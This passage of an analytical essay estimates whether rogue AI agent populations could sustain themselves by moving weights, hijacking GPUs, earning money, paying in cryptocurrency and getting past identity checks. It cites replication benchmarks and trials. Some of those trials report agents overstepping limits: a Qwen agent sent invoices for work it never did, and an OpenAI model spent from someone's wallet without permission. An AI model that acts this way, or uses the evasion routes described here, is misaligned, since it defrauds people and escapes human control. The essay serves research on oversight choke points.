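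The files also take time to move. The copy of Qwen3.5-122B was about 119 gigabytes. Sending it within an hour requires a connection of about 265 megabits a second, which is normal in a data centre. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take about 13 hours, or about an hour and a half for a four-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B. In some runs, agents avoided the upload by downloading the weights from Hugging Face.

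A model that fits on a gaming card could therefore spread among many more machines, but home routers usually block connections from outside, and most home computers don't run anything like the websites in Palisade's experiment. Malware can still get in by tricking people into running it. If one in twenty of the 394,000 Windows machines that the infostealer Lumma infected in 2025 had a graphics card large enough for Qwen3.6-27B, that would be almost 20,000 possible hosts. A gamer would probably notice, though, that most of the card's memory was in use.

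Data-centre GPUs are easier to use remotely, but they are expensive, so their owners have good reason to keep them busy and monitor what runs on them. An agent can't load a 54-gigabyte model onto an 80-gigabyte GPU that already holds another model of that size. However, Air and colleagues cite a 2024 Mandiant report in which organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. They also note that large file transfers and new model servers are routine at companies that work with AI, which makes an unauthorised copy of a model harder to recognise.

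As with stolen keys, the number of stolen machines in use at a time is the number gained per day multiplied by the number of days each is kept. If intruders gained 100 suitable GPU servers a day and kept each for 10 days, they would have 1,000 at a time. If each server ran one self-contained agent, as in Palisade's design, the population would be 1,000 agents.

The intruders could support many more agents if the agents shared servers. At the earlier estimate of 13 conversations per A100, 1,000 servers could support 13,000 coding agents or 130,000 household agents, with the harnesses running on cheap machines elsewhere. But an owner who found and disconnected one server would cut off 13 coding agents or 130 household agents, unless their harnesses could switch to another server.

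## Whether an agent can open accounts and pay its own way

An agent that earned money would need neither a stolen key nor a hacked server. It could buy inference like any other customer for as long as its income covered the bill. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give this condition for any chosen period:

expected income ≥ inference + other tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

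At the prices worked out earlier, inference alone costs $4.06 a day for the household agent and $126 a day for the coding agent on Claude Fable 5.2. On GPT-6 Luna, it costs 6 cents a day for the household agent and $3.06 a day for the coding agent.

An agent with money also needs a provider that will accept it. Most providers sell through accounts, and opening one usually takes a card or phone number that belongs to a person. Qu and colleagues therefore place the choke point for a self-funding agent at its host and its identity-linked accounts, since closing those can stop the agent however much money it has.

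### Tests of the separate skills

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has this capability to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online
- turn what it has earned or acquired into more computing power
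- install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another

The definition doesn't require a model to steal its own weights, because someone else might already have leaked them. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents on GPT-4 and Claude and tested them on 12 tasks, all easier than the full capability. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so the researchers supplied the accounts for most tasks.

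RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, 2025) tests models on 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. The five models tested could rent cloud servers but struggled with know-your-customer checks, in which a business verifies a customer's identity. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were used.

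Those scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would score about 50%. This is reasonable if an agent can keep applying for accounts until one application succeeds, but not if a provider blocks it after the first failure.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later models' results on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. Today's models are more than a year newer and would probably score higher. But AISI warns that the tasks are simplified, and passing a mock identity check does not show that an agent could pass a real bank's check.

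### What agents have earned

In 2026 several groups gave agents real money and let them try to make more. The longest trial was *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), in which six agents ran for about 12 weeks and the cost of each model call came out of their budget. The researchers removed an instruction in OpenClaw, the harness the agents ran on, that told agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. No agent earned enough to keep going before the $600 starting balance ran out, so the researchers began paying a $15 daily allowance. On day 85 a stranger bought a book of one agent's essays for $5.

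Bottleneck Labs ran two shorter trials. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working iPhone app for a day and gained it five users but no new revenue. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Almost all of them chose to stay idle for most of that time.

*Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a Manifund appeal for research funding by an agent's owner, describes how the agent looked for bounties (cash prizes for completing posted tasks). The agent made 50 submissions and won first place twice, once against 128 people.

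The newest models did no better. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. One of the other businesses, which sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

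| Trial | Length | Income | Cost or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and colleagues, six agents | About 12 weeks | $5 | $600, then $15 a day |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | 24 hours | None | $447 |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | 72 hours | None | About $2,800 for inference and $360 in purchases |
| Manifund, one agent | One month | $1.11 | About $300 for a server |
| Andon Labs, 15 businesses | 77 hours | A few sales | All 15 lost money |

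The seven Bottleneck agents each used about $133 of inference per day, close to the cost of the coding agent. Over a full month, the bounty hunter fell short of paying its own way by a factor of about 270, although its owner puts the factor at 125.

Three days is a very short time for a new business to become profitable, and Andon Labs also banned unsolicited contact with customers. The longer trials are therefore better evidence, and they point to a lack of demand as much as a lack of skill. None of the bounty hunter's submissions was rejected, yet it never sold anything directly to a customer. Masumori and colleagues cite both causes, because their agents were much worse at finding profitable problems than at solving problems they were given, and the internet offered them few ways to earn.

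Agents do far better when they don't have to find their own customers. *CoffeeBench* (2026) put models in charge of a coffee roaster in a simulated economy for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average net income of $15,925, about 380 times the cost of the $42 of inference it used. Agents could easily support themselves if real markets worked the same way.

Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase Base Records Rising AI Agent Commerce With 43M in Activity* relays one much larger real-world claim, a reported $261,395 in revenue for Felix, an agent described as running its own businesses. If all of that were profit, it would pay for the coding agent on Fable 5.2 for more than five years. But revenue isn't profit, and the claim came through Base, a payment network that benefits from such stories. The amount of human help also matters, since an agent with a famous owner may sell to the owner's followers.

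Dishonest income might be easier to get. One of Bottleneck's agents, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it hadn't done, almost four times what all seven agents cost. Bottleneck voided all the invoices immediately, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. An agent can also take money from a wallet it can access. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that failed to get free tokens for testing an app and used somebody's funded wallet without permission. Those tokens had little real value, and the model used the wallet for its assigned task rather than for its own upkeep.

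Earnings last longer with a cheap model. If the household agent ran on hardware somebody already owned, the $5 from the book would pay for 11 weeks on Luna, and the bounty hunter's $1.11 would pay for 17 days. But a small model may not be able to write the book or win the bounty.

An agent could also pay for its inference with interest on savings. At 4% interest a year, about $590 would cover the household agent's inference on Luna indefinitely, while the same agent on Fable 5.2 would need about $37,000. A person could fund such an agent with one deposit, and it wouldn't need customers. It would still need a host, a place to keep the money and a provider willing to serve it.

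### Paying and being paid in cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency wallet requires no bank or proof of identity, because whoever has its secret key controls the money. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets necessary for an agent without a human sponsor, and name OpenRouter among the services that sell model access for cryptocurrency. Sigil built an agent program called Automaton around this idea. The program pays for its own computing and stops existing if it cannot pay.

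The most widely used payment method designed for agents is x402. When a program requests something that costs money, the server replies with the price. The program then signs a payment and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays the transaction fee. Almost all payments are in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. The buyer needs no account with the seller, so x402 removes much of the sign-up problem where sellers accept it.

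Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million. In 21% of the payments, the money returned to the payer's own wallet or circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. The facilitators' sponsorship makes such traffic almost free to produce, and Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000.

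They could follow only $187,861 to a service they could name. As much as $20.3 million might have been real trade. If every dollar had gone to agents that spent it on inference at Fable 5.2 prices, it would have supported:

| Estimate of real trade | Per day | Coding agents | Household agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments traced to a named service | $671 | 5 | 165 |
| Everything not shown to be artificial | About $72,000 | About 570 | About 17,800 |

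The income was also very uneven. Of 811 recipients advertised in the main x402 catalogue, only 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Agents that sell only to other agents can't collectively earn more than those agents spend. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) looked for payers that behave like agents rather than simple scripts. After discarding suspicious traffic, Hodge attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining x402 trade to agents, and put their spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That would support at most three coding agents or 90 household agents on Fable 5.2. The test may miss agents that buy the same service repeatedly at a fixed price, so the true amount could be several times larger, but the conclusion would still hold. The bounty hunter's owner also found little trade in August 2026, with about $32,000 of x402 sales in 30 days, 68% of it through a single gift-card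 service.

Agents have spent money this way. Circle's *Meet Steve* (2026) describes eight agents with USDC wallets that bought live data over x402 and bet on three World Cup matches. They finished with a little over $10,000 between them. Circle, whose payment tools the agents used, doesn't give their starting balance, so it's unclear whether they made a profit. No agent exceeded the spending limit its builders had set.

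A wallet also gives an agent less independence than the wallet's promoters suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a system administrator can still shut down the server an agent runs on. Access to inference can be cut off too. A reseller that takes cryptocurrency for access to Claude or GPT has to pay Anthropic or OpenAI in the ordinary way, and either company could close the reseller's account or require it to identify its customers. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency for an open-weight model on a small company's processors is harder to cut off.

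### Identity checks for cloud and API customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would extend this duty to companies that rent out computing power. The best-known, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), calls for cloud companies to verify customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and to report high-risk ones to the government. That threshold would exempt ordinary customers and almost any self-funding agent, because one A100 can serve 130 household agents and is a tiny fraction of what training a leading model takes.

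The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer who opened an account of any size, and to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule applied to rented servers on which customers run software of their choice, so it probably would not have covered an agent that only bought tokens through an API. It probably would not have covered an agent with an American front person either.

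The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that its reporting requirement was based on. The rule's identity requirement comes from a separate order, issued in January 2021.

Providers also run their own checks. Amazon asks new cloud customers for a payment card and a phone number. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its models through the API, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A single agent would need only one willing person, but an operator who wanted 1,000 verified organisations within 90 days would need 1,000 people's documents.

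The checks don't establish who will use the account later. A human can pass them and hand the key to an agent, as ordinary customers do when they install OpenClaw. In every trial with published details, people set up at least some of the accounts. Masumori and colleagues did so because their agents couldn't get an identity or a wallet on their own, and Andon Labs gave each business a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. The trials are therefore better evidence of whether agents can earn money than of whether they can get past a provider's sign-up process. Faisal reports that Astra sometimes wouldn't try to sign up because it refused to accept websites' terms of service.

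### Accounts opened in bulk

Human fraudsters have had much less trouble opening accounts. Microsoft said in 2023 that the account-selling group Storm-1152 had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Most such accounts are free to open and give no access to a leading model, so the number mainly shows how well people can automate sign-ups.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One network of relays ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A lone agent wouldn't have these companies' money, staff or strong motive, but it might be able to buy accounts from the same suppliers.

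Bulk accounts get around bans and spending caps, but someone still has to pay for the usage. If each of 24,000 accounts came with $5 of free credit, the total would be $120,000, enough to run 81 household agents on Fable 5.2 for a year. After that, the operator would need a new batch of accounts or an income.

Simple agents that can pay would need few accounts. Running the household agent on Luna for 250,000 hosts costs $16,000 a day, which about 960 accounts could cover if each could spend $500 a month. Running the coding agent on Fable 5.2 for the same number of hosts would take about 1.9 million such accounts and an income of $31 million a day.

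### The precedent of spam and its banks

*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, is the best evidence that payment can be a choke point. The researchers collected spam emails for three months and followed the links to see which computers and companies each sale depended on. They also attempted 120 purchases, mostly of medicines, fake luxury items and pirated software. The 56 that went through revealed which banks received the money.

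Spammers used many web addresses and servers and could replace them cheaply, but Levchenko and colleagues found that just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. Few banks would accept these sellers, and switching to a new one took time and money. The researchers suggested that the banks issuing customers' cards could refuse to pay those few banks for such goods. In a 2012 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that brand owners' complaints to the card networks got merchant accounts shut and badly hurt the sellers.

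The comparison fits an agent that sells to the public. Most people pay by card or bank transfer, so the agent needs a merchant account, which payment companies can refuse or close. Bottleneck's Qwen agent sent its false invoices through the payment company Stripe, which could have frozen any payments. An agent can move to a new host within an hour, but getting another merchant account may take days and require another person's documents.

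The comparison with spam fits much less well when the agent is the buyer. Spammers had to receive money from millions of people who would use only ordinary cards. An agent has to pay just one seller, and any seller of computing can choose to take cryptocurrency. Spammers also needed a bank for every sale, whereas an agent can buy a graphics card once and run an open-weight model on it for years. Payment controls therefore seem more likely to stop agents from collecting money than from spending it.

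### Whether paying for computing is the easy part to stop

AI safety researchers disagree about whether agents could pay their own way. Some accept that agents might make money through crime that would be hard to prevent, but think it would be fairly easy to stop them from buying computing with the proceeds. This argument is strongest for large populations, because more agents need more processors and leave more traces, and the sellers of processors are businesses that governments can inspect. On this view, a world able to agree on slowing down AI development could also agree to keep computing away from agents without owners. Even if some of these agents obtained processors, they would have far fewer than the leading AI companies and would fall further behind them.

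Their opponents reply that nobody tracks most of the world's GPUs. One opponent had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. At the earlier estimate of seven conversations per pair of H100s, those 24 GPUs could serve 84 coding agents on a mid-sized Qwen model. Agents could also pay people to buy cards in shops or set up fake startups, or move to countries with looser rules. If they worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own suppliers and security, police would have to find every group. Governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks, even with great effort.

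Large models make this harder because they must run across several servers. One rough calculation from the dispute assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, running on 20 servers with eight H100s apiece. Each server has to pass about 32 kilobytes to the next for every token, so a connection of one gigabyte a second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Even half that rate would keep the processors about 20–25% busy. The servers therefore might not need the special links found inside an AI company's data centre, and an operator could perhaps rent them in smaller, less noticeable lots. At the rents used earlier, the 20 servers would cost roughly $9,600 to $15,400 a day.

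The two sides disagree more about whether anyone could remove the last agents than about how many agents there could be. Those who doubt that governments could shut down every agent also doubt that agents could get as much as 5% of the world's GPUs, and they expect controls to tighten over time. Blocking purchases looks like a practical way to keep a population small but a much less practical way to eliminate it.

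Both sides also assume that the agents have money. In the 2026 trials, agents ran at a loss even with bank accounts, cards and willing providers, and these losses limited them without anyone blocking a payment. That limit could disappear quickly if agents get better at finding customers, or if their operators let them steal.
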